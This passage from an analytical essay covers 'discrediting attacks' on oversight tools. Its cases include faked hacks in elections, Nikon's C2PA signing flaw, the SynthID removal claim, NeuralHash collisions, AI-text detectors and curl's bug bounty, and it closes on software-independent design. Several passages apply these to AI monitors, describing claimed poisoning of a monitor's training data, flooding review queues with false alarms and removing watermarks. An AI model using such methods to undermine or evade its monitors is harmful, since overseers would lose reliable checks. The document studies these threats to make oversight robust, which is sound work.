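In Britain, the leak led the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee to investigate cycling. Its report, *Combatting doping in sport* (2018), examines the exemptions that Bradley Wiggins, winner of the 2012 Tour de France, received in 2011, 2012 and 2013. They allowed him to use triamcinolone, a powerful anti-inflammatory drug that can also help riders lose weight without losing strength. Wiggins said he took it for asthma and allergies, and that it put him "back on a level playing field".

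Several witnesses thought that athletes had abused the system. Wiggins's former coach said that it used to be common for athletes to use exemptions to "find gains". A former president of the UCI, cycling's governing body, said the doctor who had approved Wiggins's exemptions had told him that some riders in major races were taking such drugs on exemptions they didn't need. One medical expert pointed out that 70 percent of British Olympic swimmers had asthma and none needed an exemption, because they managed the condition with permitted treatments.

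None of this shows that Wiggins broke the rules, which allowed the drug with an exemption, but the hackers did expose a real weakness while making a false accusation. They attached a famous name to a known concern. As the UCI noted in its response to the report, an independent commission had raised the same concern in 2015, a year before the leak.

The campaign reached at least the second of the four links, because people with power over sport came to believe that the flaw mattered. But they asked for stricter oversight. The members of parliament complained that Britain's anti-doping bodies had too little money and too few powers. WADA has banned all injections of drugs like triamcinolone during competition since 2022. Russia's athletics federation stayed suspended for doping until 2023.

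Exemptions also survived. The International Testing Agency, which runs anti-doping programmes for many sports, received about 850 applications for them in 2025, up from about 650 in 2023, according to ITA (2026). It attributes the growth to more sports federations using its services. The agency now publishes anonymous figures on exemptions to build trust, and maintains that no scientific evidence shows an exemption gives an unfair advantage. That is hard to reconcile with what the cyclists said, although they were mostly describing people who had no genuine need for the drug.

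### A fake hack with real data

The Iranian case shows how a small real flaw can make a much larger fake one convincing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Two Iranian Nationals For Cyber-Enabled Disinformation* summarises the indictment of Seyyed Mohammad Hosein Musa Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian, two contractors for an Iranian company. According to prosecutors, the contractors' group tried to break into the voter websites of about eleven American states in September and October 2020. It succeeded in one state, where a misconfigured computer let it download information on more than 100,000 voters.

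The group then made a video that seemed to show a member of the Proud Boys, an American far-right organisation, hacking state websites and using stolen details to create absentee ballots for overseas voters. The voters' details were real, but the group had staged the break-ins on its own server. The ballot fraud was also impossible as shown, because the federal programme for overseas voters does not work that way.

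Still posing as Proud Boys, the group sent the video to Republican members of Congress, advisers to President Trump and journalists, with a message claiming that the Democratic Party planned to exploit "serious security vulnerabilities" to alter postal ballots and register voters who didn't exist. It sent a different message to tens of thousands of registered Democrats, threatening them with violence unless they changed party and voted for Trump. According to Iran Watch's *Indictment of Seyyed Mohammad Hosein Musa Kazemi and Sajjad Kashian* (2021), the whole campaign was meant to intimidate and influence voters, undermine their confidence and sow discord.

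American officials responded unusually fast. On 21 October 2020, the day after the threatening emails began to arrive in large numbers, the directors of national intelligence and the FBI publicly blamed Iran. The director of national intelligence also said that the video's claims about fraudulent ballots were untrue. The FBI had also warned an American media company that the group had broken into its network. The hackers tried to get back in the day after the election, apparently to publish more false claims, but their stolen passwords no longer worked.

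The count went ahead, and the programme for overseas voters is still running. The video's effect on trust would be hard to isolate, because millions of Americans were also hearing claims of fraud from their own politicians. The officials' quick response probably helped, but they also had an easier job than WADA because they could truthfully say that the method shown in the video would not work. WADA had to defend a system that some athletes really had abused.

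### Perception hacking

Gleicher (2020), then Facebook's head of security policy, used the Iranian campaign to illustrate a broader tactic called perception hacking. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* defined it as "an attempt to weaponize uncertainty to sow distrust and division". The attackers exploit people's existing expectation of widespread interference to make themselves look more powerful than they are. Before the 2018 midterm elections, for example, Russian operators falsely claimed that they had a large presence on social media and controlled the result.

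A perception hacker may exaggerate an attack on an oversight tool rather than a flaw in it. For example, they could claim to have secretly corrupted an agent monitor's training data two years ago. They would not need to name any harmful action that the monitor had missed. Even if the operator tested the monitor thoroughly and found nothing wrong, it would struggle to prove that nobody had tampered with the data.

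Facebook believed that such claims were becoming more common because real influence campaigns were getting harder to hide. Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* (2020) explains that companies and governments had become better at removing fake networks before they had much effect. If Facebook was right, better security pushes some attackers from subversion towards discrediting attacks. The explanation is plausible, but Facebook had an interest in showing that its security had improved.

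The Iranian operators had little reach on Facebook. They used a single fake account, created in October 2020, to spread the claims there. Facebook's investigators then found a wider network, mostly inactive since May 2019, whose pages had about 120 followers and whose Instagram accounts had about 700. Gleicher called campaigns like these "small and ineffective" and warned that the attackers want people to overstate their importance.

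That advice is awkward to follow, since denying a false claim also repeats it. Facebook publicised the Iranian operation in the same post that asked readers not to exaggerate it. Saying nothing is risky too, because people may hear the claim anyway and take silence as confirmation. As a compromise, Gleicher gave the size of each network along with the accusation, so that readers could judge how much it mattered. A monitor's operator could likewise report, for example, that an attacker had sent 40 messages and that none had changed the monitor's results.

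Small networks don't represent every deceptive campaign on the platform, however. *How Deceptive Online Networks Reached Millions in the US 2020 Elections*, from NYU's CSMaP, examined 49 networks that Facebook's parent company had identified around the 2020 election. Together they reached millions of people, but 36 of the 49 were out to make money, so the total is a poor measure of the reach of political operations like Iran's.

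### Public data presented as stolen

An even easier way to fake a hack uses voter registration records, which anybody can buy or request in most of the United States. Without a break-in or a video, a person can post part of the file and claim to have broken into the election system.

In September 2020, the FBI and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, published *False Claims of Hacked Voter Information Likely Intended to Cast Doubt*, a warning about false claims that voter databases had been hacked. In *Just So You Know* (2024), they called the use of voter data as false proof of a hack one of the most common tactics for undermining confidence in elections. The agencies said they had no information that any cyberattack had ever changed voter registrations, stopped an eligible person from voting or compromised the integrity of a ballot. In October 2024, they also warned that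 foreign governments were knowingly spreading false claims about election security.

The agencies' main argument is that if anybody can buy the file, having it is almost no evidence of a hack, because a liar is about as likely to have it as a real hacker. The same reasoning applies to oversight tools. If an operator publishes the list of topics its misuse classifier blocks, someone who offers that list as proof of having broken into the classifier has proved very little.

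The argument that such records are probably public does not apply to the Iranian group, which had stolen its data. An official who gave that reply would have been wrong, and having to correct it could have done more damage than the group's original claim. The agencies therefore also said that when hackers have obtained voter information in recent elections, it has not affected the voting or the results. That point holds whether the records were stolen or public.

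They also advised people to be sceptical of claims of intrusion and to rely on state and local officials for information. This advice is weak protection for voters who already distrust officials. Election audits that let outsiders check a count are likely to persuade more of these voters.

### The 2026 midterms

By the midterm elections of November 2026, some local officials distrusted the federal agencies that had issued those warnings. Officials across the political spectrum told NPR that they avoided sharing voter data or security information with the federal government, as LAist reported. DiMolfetta (2026) described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*. In September, a letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2026) complained that the administration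 had removed hundreds of CISA staff.

Early in President Trump's second term, political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it, according to Raw Story's *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026). In Mannix's longer account, *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (2026), critics accuse the administration of undermining the agency.

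Security researchers often hack voting machines to get them fixed, and some of the flaws they find are serious. The request alone doesn't show whether the appointees wanted to repair the machines or discredit them. Much depends on how an agency presents the results. Participants at one security conference changed votes and installed software on voting machines, but PolitiFact notes that they could do this partly because they had physical access. Election officials lock machines away and keep them under video surveillance. Halderman, a computer scientist who studies voting machines, told PolitiFact that there is no evidence anyone has used such flaws to attack a real American election.

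In a separate federal study, a contractor called Mojave examined voting machines from Puerto Rico and found no evidence that anyone had hacked them. Mojave's side believes the government ended its work partly because it had not found the "smoking gun" that some officials wanted, according to Defense One (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says the contract ended because the analysis was complete. If Mojave is right, officials dropped a check partly because its result was inconvenient, without needing to find a flaw in it.

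In October, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee said that colleagues had prepared in case Trump did not accept the results, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026). All these reports date from before the vote, and most concern the American government's own conduct. None shows that a foreign government carried out a perception hack against the midterms. Evidence may still appear, since prosecutors announced the charges over the Iranian video a year after the election it concerned.

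### Nvidia's H20 chips

A 2025 dispute over AI chips is harder to classify. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for sale in China under US export controls. In May 2025, members of the US Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location after export. The location check was meant to detect smuggling, so it would be an oversight tool, but at that stage it was only a proposal.

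In one such check, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The check reveals roughly where the chip is but gives nobody control over it, unlike a backdoor, which is a hidden way to get into a device or control it.

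On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

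Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would allow remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips have no "kill switches" and should not have them, because hackers could exploit any such mechanism. Reber was addressing American policy makers as much as China. Nvidia had a commercial interest in both claims, since it wanted to keep its Chinese customers and avoid new requirements at home.

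The American proposal was real and tracking chips was technically possible, but the alleged backdoor remains unproven. The Chinese regulator may have been sincerely worried, since a rival government was openly discussing how to track the chips. It may instead have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, gain an advantage in trade talks, or make location checks politically difficult. It would be wrong to call the allegation a discrediting attack, because the regulator's motive cannot be determined from the public record.

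In the weeks after the allegation, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, but they had other possible reasons, and their decision concerned the chip rather than the location check. American supporters of location checks did not give up, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets owners monitor their chips, including where the chips are. The allegation may still have made foreign buyers more suspicious of any compulsory check, because a buyer who can't inspect a chip's inner workings can't easily tell a location check from a backdoor.

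### The campaigns that nobody records

None of these documented cases had an AI system as the adversary, and none of the campaigns provoked errors as the laboratory attacks did. Their operators exposed flaws, faked them or exaggerated their own power, all of which require publicity. An attacker who instead quietly fills a moderation queue with false alarms leaves traces only in the company's own logs, which the company has little reason to publish.

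Researchers who study influence campaigns face the same problem on a larger scale. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* counted 147 operations between 2018 and 2020 using Facebook's and Twitter's announcements of what they had removed. The study of 49 networks likewise covered only networks the platform had identified. Neither can include operations the companies missed or chose not to announce.

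Failed campaigns often go unrecorded because they have no visible effect. A reporter ignores an email, or a moderator removes a strange batch of posts in an afternoon. Successful campaigns can be just as hard to see, because an institution that has dropped a tool usually believes the tool was bad and doesn't look for an adversary. If the tool's developer suggests there was one, it sounds like an excuse.

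This makes it impossible to estimate a success rate from the known cases. Suppose that adversaries run 100 campaigns and 20 of them get a tool dropped, a true success rate of 20 percent. If investigators trace 5 of the successes and 40 of the failures, only 11 percent of the recorded campaigns will be successes. If they trace 10 successes and 10 failures, the figure will be 50 percent. Someone who has only the record cannot tell whether it overstates or understates the true rate.

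The recorded cases probably also overrepresent careless attackers. The GRU officers were caught partly because they made clumsy mistakes. A Canadian anti-doping official found a message in his sent folder that he had never written, signed "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". According to the indictment, logs at the US Anti-Doping Agency showed 24,227 attempts to break into one website. During those attempts, the hackers tried to switch the site's language from English to Russian.

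In April 2018, some of the officers who had stolen and published WADA's records were caught in The Hague trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which was investigating the poisoning of a former GRU officer in Britain. The attempt ended too early to show whether they planned to publish what they stole or only to read it.

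## AI oversight tools after a real or alleged flaw

Institutions also drop tools that nobody has set out to discredit. In each of the five cases below, a checking tool had a real or alleged flaw, but nobody has proved that anyone was trying to destroy trust in it. The cases therefore give a rough idea of how much damage a flaw does without an organised campaign.

### Nikon's signed photographs

A watermark hides a signal in a picture, but a picture can also carry a signed record of where it came from. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera that follows the standard works roughly like this:

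1. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera notes details such as the time and the camera model. It also computes a hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the picture at all.
2. The camera signs the notes and the hash with a secret key.
3. It attaches a certificate that vouches for the key.
4. Later, a checking program recomputes the hash, tests the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

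A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the camera signed it. It can be evidence of what was in front of the lens only if the camera never signs a picture it didn't take.

Nikon added image signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, as part of a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators whose work has to be trustworthy. About a week later, a photographer named Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, he used a second Z6III, without the signing function, to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He then put its memory card into the signing camera and used the multiple-exposure mode to combine that picture with a black frame, taken with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result, and a public verification site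 accepted it.

The signature was mathematically correct, but the camera had signed an image it should have rejected. Within weeks, Horshack also converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's file format and got the camera to sign it.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, nine days after launch, and later told users by email that it was revoking every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* explains why this didn't stop the forgeries:

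- The suspension kept new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service.
- Checking programs can look up whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, but by default the available ones didn't. When Horshack forced them to look, his forgeries failed, as they should.

Nikon couldn't fix the second problem because other people maintain those programs. Horshack asked the developers of one of them to make the check automatic. He also said that Nikon had done everything it could to deal with the flaw quickly and thoroughly, which suggests he didn't want the service gone.

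The revocation also hurt honest photographers. Their signatures looked the same as the forged ones, so Nikon withdrew them all and told users they could no longer use the credentials to prove where a picture came from.

The "temporary" suspension has lasted more than a year. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) described the service as still disabled on 25 August 2026. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists several fixes to burst shooting and autofocus in the camera's next firmware update, but no changes to signing. Nikon had promised to announce the service's return, so it is probably still off.

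Nobody measured the third link in the chain from flaw to abandonment, so this case doesn't show the complete chain. Nikon may have believed in its design throughout and found the repair difficult. Suspending the service also caused little disruption, because it was nine days old and officially in beta, and few customers relied on it yet. Given what Nikon knew in September 2025, suspending it was plainly right, because a signing service that signs forgeries is worse than none. The decision to stay offline for a year is harder to judge without knowing how difficult the repair is.

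The flaw doesn't seem to have deterred other camera makers. Pageau (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*, that Sony had launched a service that lets users share verification results for their pictures as web reports. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can also check whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject rather than a flat image on a screen. This addresses a trick similar to Horshack's, though Sony doesn't present it as a response to Nikon's problem.

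### The claim about SynthID

Nikon admitted its flaw within days, but Google denied that its SynthID watermark had the flaw a developer claimed to have found in April 2026. Weatherbed reported the dispute for The Verge in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* The developer, who uses the name Aloshdenny, published code and said he had used 200 images made with Google's Gemini to work out how the watermark operates. He claimed this made it possible to strip the watermark from AI images and add it to other pictures.

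His own account was more modest than the headline claim. He said he couldn't delete the watermark, only confuse the detector until it failed, and he praised the engineering. A Google spokesperson replied that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". The quoted reply doesn't rule out occasional removal, and it doesn't address adding the watermark to a genuine photograph, which would do more harm to the detector's reputation. Weatherbed hadn't tried the code but concluded that ordinary users couldn't yet download a tool and use it to trick detectors.

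A later test supports part of the claim. *MarkNull* (2026), a research paper on removing watermarks, reports that SynthID survived one kind of attack on 20 images but failed badly against stronger ones. The test used different methods from Aloshdenny's, so it doesn't show that his code works, and it provides no evidence about forgery. Another problem is that the researchers measured success by asking the Gemini chatbot whether each image still carried the watermark, because Google hadn't published its detection code.

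Gemini gave unreliable answers. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that it seemed to mix up results within a single chat, and that under certain conditions it consistently gave both false alarms and misses. In January, The Intercept (2026) had checked a doctored image posted by the White House and got contradictory answers about whether Google's AI had altered it. Some of the watermarks that *MarkNull* counted as removed may therefore still have been there.

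Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, reports that Gemini correctly identified a picture of two American politicians with a McDonald's mascot as fake, but added that the original photograph, without the mascot, dated from March 2024. As far as Novak could tell, no such photograph exists. Here the watermark worked and the chatbot's commentary was wrong, but a user who learned of the mistake could easily blame both.

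These errors seem a better reason for doubt than Aloshdenny's project. He was searching for a weakness and, by his own account, had a lot of free time, whereas two of the three errors came up while journalists were checking suspicious material as part of their normal work. As the Bayesian example showed, a failure found by chance should count for more than one that somebody searched for.

Other companies kept adopting the watermark. On 19 May 2026, about a month after the claim, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would put SynthID in the images its tools generate. It extended this to audio in July. The timing suggests that the claim didn't deter OpenAI, but a partnership like this takes time to arrange, so OpenAI may have decided before April. The adoption also doesn't show that OpenAI tested the claim and found it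 false.

OpenAI also had less to lose than a company that relied on SynthID alone, because it attaches C2PA records too. These carry more detail than a watermark but disappear when somebody takes a screenshot, which a watermark usually survives. OpenAI said in advance that "no detection method is foolproof", and its checker draws no conclusion when it finds neither signal, so the company has less to retract when somebody removes a watermark.

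In July 2026, fact-checkers at Snopes used the SynthID watermark in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed to show that it was fake, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Google opened its detector to everyone in October. The detector now also recognises images from OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Romero reports that Apple's models will follow. Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact reported that the detector had flagged apparently real pictures, and Google responded by updating it rather than taking it down.

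Google would have found it much harder than Nikon to abandon its system. Google's tools had produced more than 100 billion images and videos by the spring of 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). If Google stopped running the detector, nobody could use the watermarks already in circulation.

### Apple's plan to scan for abuse images

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. The check relied on perceptual hashing. Unlike the C2PA hash in Nikon's camera, which has to change when anyone alters the file, a perceptual hash has to stay the same when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture, so that a scanner can still recognise it.

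Apple's version, NeuralHash, used a neural network to describe a picture in 128 numbers and reduced these to a 96-bit fingerprint. The phone would compare each fingerprint with a list supplied by child-protection organisations. Apple would learn nothing about a user's matches until there were about 30 of them. A person would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching pictures and decide whether to report the account.

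Two different pictures with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Some collisions are inevitable, since there are far more possible pictures than fingerprints. They are also fairly easy to make on purpose, because a fingerprint that tolerates small changes lets an attacker alter a picture gradually and see its fingerprint get closer to the target's. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software, and others quickly produced a patch of grey noise with the same fingerprint as a photograph of a dog.

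The collisions could have wasted reviewers' time, but they were unlikely to get an innocent person reported. Apple reported three false matches in a test of 100 million innocent pictures. At that rate, somebody with 100,000 photographs should expect 0.003 false matches, and reaching 30 by accident is practically impossible. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if an adversary sent someone 30 doctored pictures. But the adversary would need fingerprints from a list that Apple kept encrypted. The pictures would also have to match under a second hash on Apple's servers, and a human reviewer would then see that they were harmless. Apple also said that the extracted program wasn't the final version.

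The privacy objections were harder to answer. Abelson and colleagues argued that no technical barrier limited such a scanner to child abuse material. Governments could demand that companies add other material to the list, and users would have no way to check what their phones were looking for. They described such scanning as bulk interception on people's own devices. Better hashing would not have helped, because a scanner that never made a mistake would be even more useful to a government that wanted to find banned political pictures.

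Apple paused the plan in September 2021, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers, and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter, an Apple executive wrote that scanning everyone's private storage would give data thieves new openings and could lead to bulk surveillance. The executive didn't cite collisions as a reason. Companies may revise their stated reasons afterwards, and the pictures of the dog and the grey noise probably helped the critics in the first weeks. But the privacy objections probably decided the matter, because they would have remained even if Apple had eliminated every collision, whereas resolving them would also have resolved the objections about collisions.

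In December 2024, a woman whose abuse as a child had been photographed and shared sued Apple for dropping the scanner.

### AI-text detectors at universities

Universities use a different kind of detector to catch students who hand in essays written by AI. These programs usually have no watermark to look for, so they check whether the style resembles a model's. Because a person's style sometimes does too, the programs can flag essays that students wrote themselves.

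Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, after several months of use. Turnitin claimed a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Vanderbilt pointed out that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so even that rate could have meant about 750 wrongful flags. It also objected that Turnitin gave no detailed account of how the detector identified AI-written text.

The figure of 750 holds only if students wrote every paper themselves. Suppose instead that AI wrote 10 percent of the papers and that the detector finds 85 percent of those, roughly the rate Turnitin has claimed. It would make 6,375 correct flags and 675 false ones, so about 90 percent of its flags would be right. That is a far higher share than for the intrusion detectors and agent monitors in the earlier examples.

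In this case the detector makes 9.4 correct flags for every false one, so switching it off makes sense if wrongly accusing a student is more than 9.4 times as bad as missing a cheat. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under that rule, the detector should be switched off, but only just. If AI wrote 11 percent of the papers, the ratio would rise to 10.5 and the detector should stay on under the same rule.

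Students have used AI much more since 2023, so this argument alone should have brought the detectors back. Universities have gone on dropping them, probably because they doubt the claimed error rates and because a lecturer can't check a flag. A lecturer who sees "80 percent AI" has only the essay and the student's denial. The errors may also fall unevenly. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays by people who had learned English as a foreign language. (Their sample was only 91 essays, and Turnitin's detector was not one of the seven.)

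The Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI. It dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, including any in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. The University of Cape Town stopped in October 2025, and Curtin University in Western Australia in January 2026. Many other universities still use AI detectors.

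OpenAI withdrew its AI text detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, a decision few people would dispute. By the company's figures, the detector caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing.

Some of the publicity against detectors was still unfair. Critics showed that detectors labelled the US Constitution as AI-written. The result was real, but the Constitution appears so often in models' training text that every word of it is predictable to them. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will treat a first-year essay.

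### The curl project's bug bounty

The last case shows what AI can do to a common way of finding flaws, although it doesn't involve an AI oversight tool. Curl is a free program for transferring data that is installed on billions of devices. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders who reported security flaws. It spent more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. AI companies run similar programmes for people who find ways around their safeguards.

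Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments at the end of January 2026. More than 15 percent of reports had once described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5 percent did. Many of the rest were long, confident, AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg had said that three or four people typically looked at each report, often for half an hour or more. With three people and half an hour each, each real vulnerability took about 10 hours of work to find when 15 percent of reports were good, and 30 hours when 5 percent were.

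Most of the senders presumably wanted the bounty money, which they could get only if the bounty survived, and nothing suggests that they wanted to discredit it. The effect still resembled an oversight saturation attack, because a flood of false reports used up the reviewers' time until the institution changed the system. A hostile group could have done the same with a language model and some time, and Stenberg might never have noticed that the reports were an attack.

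The project still accepts vulnerability reports but no longer pays for them. This removes the main reason to send worthless reports, but also one reason to send good ones.

### Comparing the outcomes

| Tool | Flaw | Proof | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon's photo signing | Camera signed pictures it hadn't taken | Forgeries that passed a public checker | Suspension, then revocation of all certificates | Still off in August 2026 |
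| SynthID | Alleged removal and copying of the watermark | Published code, with a partial admission that removal failed | Denial | OpenAI adopted it a month later |
| Apple's scanner | Different pictures with the same fingerprint | Collisions that others could reproduce | Apple pointed to its other safeguards | Paused after a month, dropped in 2022, mainly over privacy |
| AI-text detectors | False accusations against students | Dismissed cases and tests on human writing | Some universities required other evidence | Several universities switched them off |
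| curl's bug bounty | Too many worthless reports | The project's own records | Public warnings to senders | Payments ended, reports still accepted |

The strength of the proof only partly explains this. Anybody could run Horshack's picture through a public checker and see it pass, so Nikon had little to dispute. Outsiders who wanted to settle the argument between Aloshdenny and Google could consult only a chatbot, which gave contradictory answers. But the proof against NeuralHash was also easy to reproduce, and Apple still had reasonable answers to it.

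How hard a tool is to stop using seems to matter at least as much. Nikon's service was nine days old and Apple's had never started, so stopping disappointed few existing users. A university can switch off a text detector and go back to judging essays as it did before. Google, by contrast, had billions of marked images and several partners. CrowdStrike's customers stayed after the 2024 outage for similar reasons. If this is right, an attack is most likely to succeed in a tool's first weeks, and a company that launches one before it is ready takes a bigger risk than it may realise. Five well-known cases can't establish this, especially since tools that survive a minor flaw seldom make the news.

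### The case against calling critics attackers

Some of these tools deserved to be dropped. This is a problem for the idea of a discrediting attack, because an operator can use the term to dismiss anyone who reports a flaw, even a real one.

Companies did this long before the term existed. In February 2020, three MIT researchers publicly reported serious weaknesses in Voatz, a smartphone voting app that West Virginia had used for some overseas voters. Voatz replied that the researchers' true aim was to disrupt the election and make people doubt its security. A month later, a security firm that Voatz had helped hire confirmed the findings and added dozens more. West Virginia dropped the app. Anyone who dismissed the findings because of the researchers' alleged motives would have kept a voting system with serious flaws.

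Horshack would also look suspicious to a nervous operator. He put his own name on the first forgery, followed it with a funnier one, and told people about it on a public forum. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* adds that he planned to release the program that converted the AI image, because it had other uses. An adversary who wanted to ruin Nikon's service might have done all of this, but many honest security researchers do the same things, so an operator who tries to guess motives from public behaviour will accuse many innocent people.

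One reply is that an institution rarely needs to know the critic's motive, only whether the flaw is real, what the downsides of keeping the tool are, and how hard the critic had to search to find the flaw. An operator can ask how many attempts it took without accusing anyone.

This answers most of the objection, but it relies on the operator to estimate how hard the critic searched, and the operator benefits from a high estimate. A company that says a critic "must have tried thousands of prompts" should have to produce the logs. If it can't, the institution should rely on the critic's report or have someone outside the company repeat the test.

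An institution can be right to abandon a tool even when an attack led it to do so. This answers another complaint, that the concept favours keeping tools because it seems to treat a manager who switches off a bad detector as having lost to an attacker. Suppose a company that sells essays to students had paid for a campaign against text detectors. Despite the company's bad motives, a university with thousands of disputed cases might have been right to switch its detector off. As in the earlier calculations, the decision depends on the tool's errors and the alternatives.

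A more radical view is that people trust some of these tools too much, so discrediting them helps the public. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that watermarks and detectors may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in whatever the tools mark as genuine. Novak similarly worries about people who conclude that a picture is real because they find no SynthID watermark in it.

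Researchers who break watermarks also disagree about this. TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* quotes two of them. Soheil Feizi doubts that watermarking is a good use of companies' resources, and suggests that people may have to get used to having no reliable way to flag AI images. Tom Goldstein thinks a system that catches only some fakes is fine. He expects sophisticated people always to get around it, but regards stopping the careless ones as a form of harm reduction.

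They more or less agree on the technical facts but differ over what users will make of an imperfect tool. Goldstein's position works only if people treat a missing watermark as no information, rather than as proof of authenticity. Who is right might therefore depend on how the result is worded. When Novak gave Google's site a picture made with Grok, which doesn't use SynthID, the site displayed a message that the picture was "unlikely" to come from a SynthID partner but might come from another company's AI. Some people will read only the first half of that message. OpenAI's refusal to draw any conclusion is safer, although users may find it less helpful.

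When people trust a tool too much, an institution can often correct this by claiming less for the tool. The Australian Catholic University did this when it refused to treat a detector's report as sufficient evidence. It later dropped the detector, which suggests that a tool may not be worth using if its results need independent proof every time.

Giving up the concept is also risky. An institution that treats every complaint as sincere criticism has no defence against a flood of bad ones, as curl's volunteers found. Stenberg responded by warning that the project would ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time with worthless reports. He was judging the reports, which anyone can check against the code, so he didn't have to decide whether the sender was malicious, greedy or fooled by a chatbot. The quality of a report is a much better basis for a penalty than a guess about motives.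 But the warning might still deter a nervous beginner from reporting a real vulnerability.

Judging reports by how they were made would have been worse. In September 2025, a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible flaws he had found with AI tools. Many were real, and the project fixed about 50 bugs as a result. If Stenberg had rejected everything that came from an AI, he would have saved his volunteers many hours but left those bugs in the program.

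## Designs that keep their standing after a known compromise

Anyone can check a bug report about curl against the program's code, but the operator of a monitor or a watermark detector often has nothing comparable to show a sceptic. People arguing about a flaw then have to decide whom to trust. Election researchers have worked on this problem for two decades because losing candidates have a motive to discredit the count. They propose gathering evidence about the result that doesn't depend on the machine that produced it.

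### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006) set out the basic requirement in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*. They call a system software-independent if a bug or alteration in its software, even one that nobody notices, can't change the outcome of an election in a way that nobody could detect.

A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test because, if it records a vote for Smith as a vote for Jones, there is no other record to compare it with. If the machine also prints each vote on paper for the voter to check, a recount can reveal the error. The system is strongly software-independent if officials can then correct the result without holding the election again, for instance because the law lets them count the paper as the official ballots.

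Testing the machine beforehand is a poor substitute. Rivest and Wack mention a system that held only 3,000 votes when officials expected it to hold 10,000. The election lost 4,400 votes and officials had to rerun part of it, yet trial votes on election day would probably not have exposed the problem. *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) argues more generally that voters can interact with a voting machine in too many ways for random tests to cover. An AI monitor can receive an even wider range of inputs.

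### Contestable and defensible systems

Software independence leaves open who notices an error and whether that person can convince anybody else. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, therefore defined two further properties:

- **Contestable:** Whenever faulty software changes the outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy.
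- **Defensible:** Whenever the reported outcome is right, the system can produce convincing public evidence that it is right, whatever malfunctions occurred.

Without defensibility, anyone can falsely claim that the system malfunctioned, and officials can't prove otherwise. Appel and colleagues call this "crying wolf", which is the same as faking a flaw in an oversight tool. Without contestability, people who find a real flaw can't prove it.

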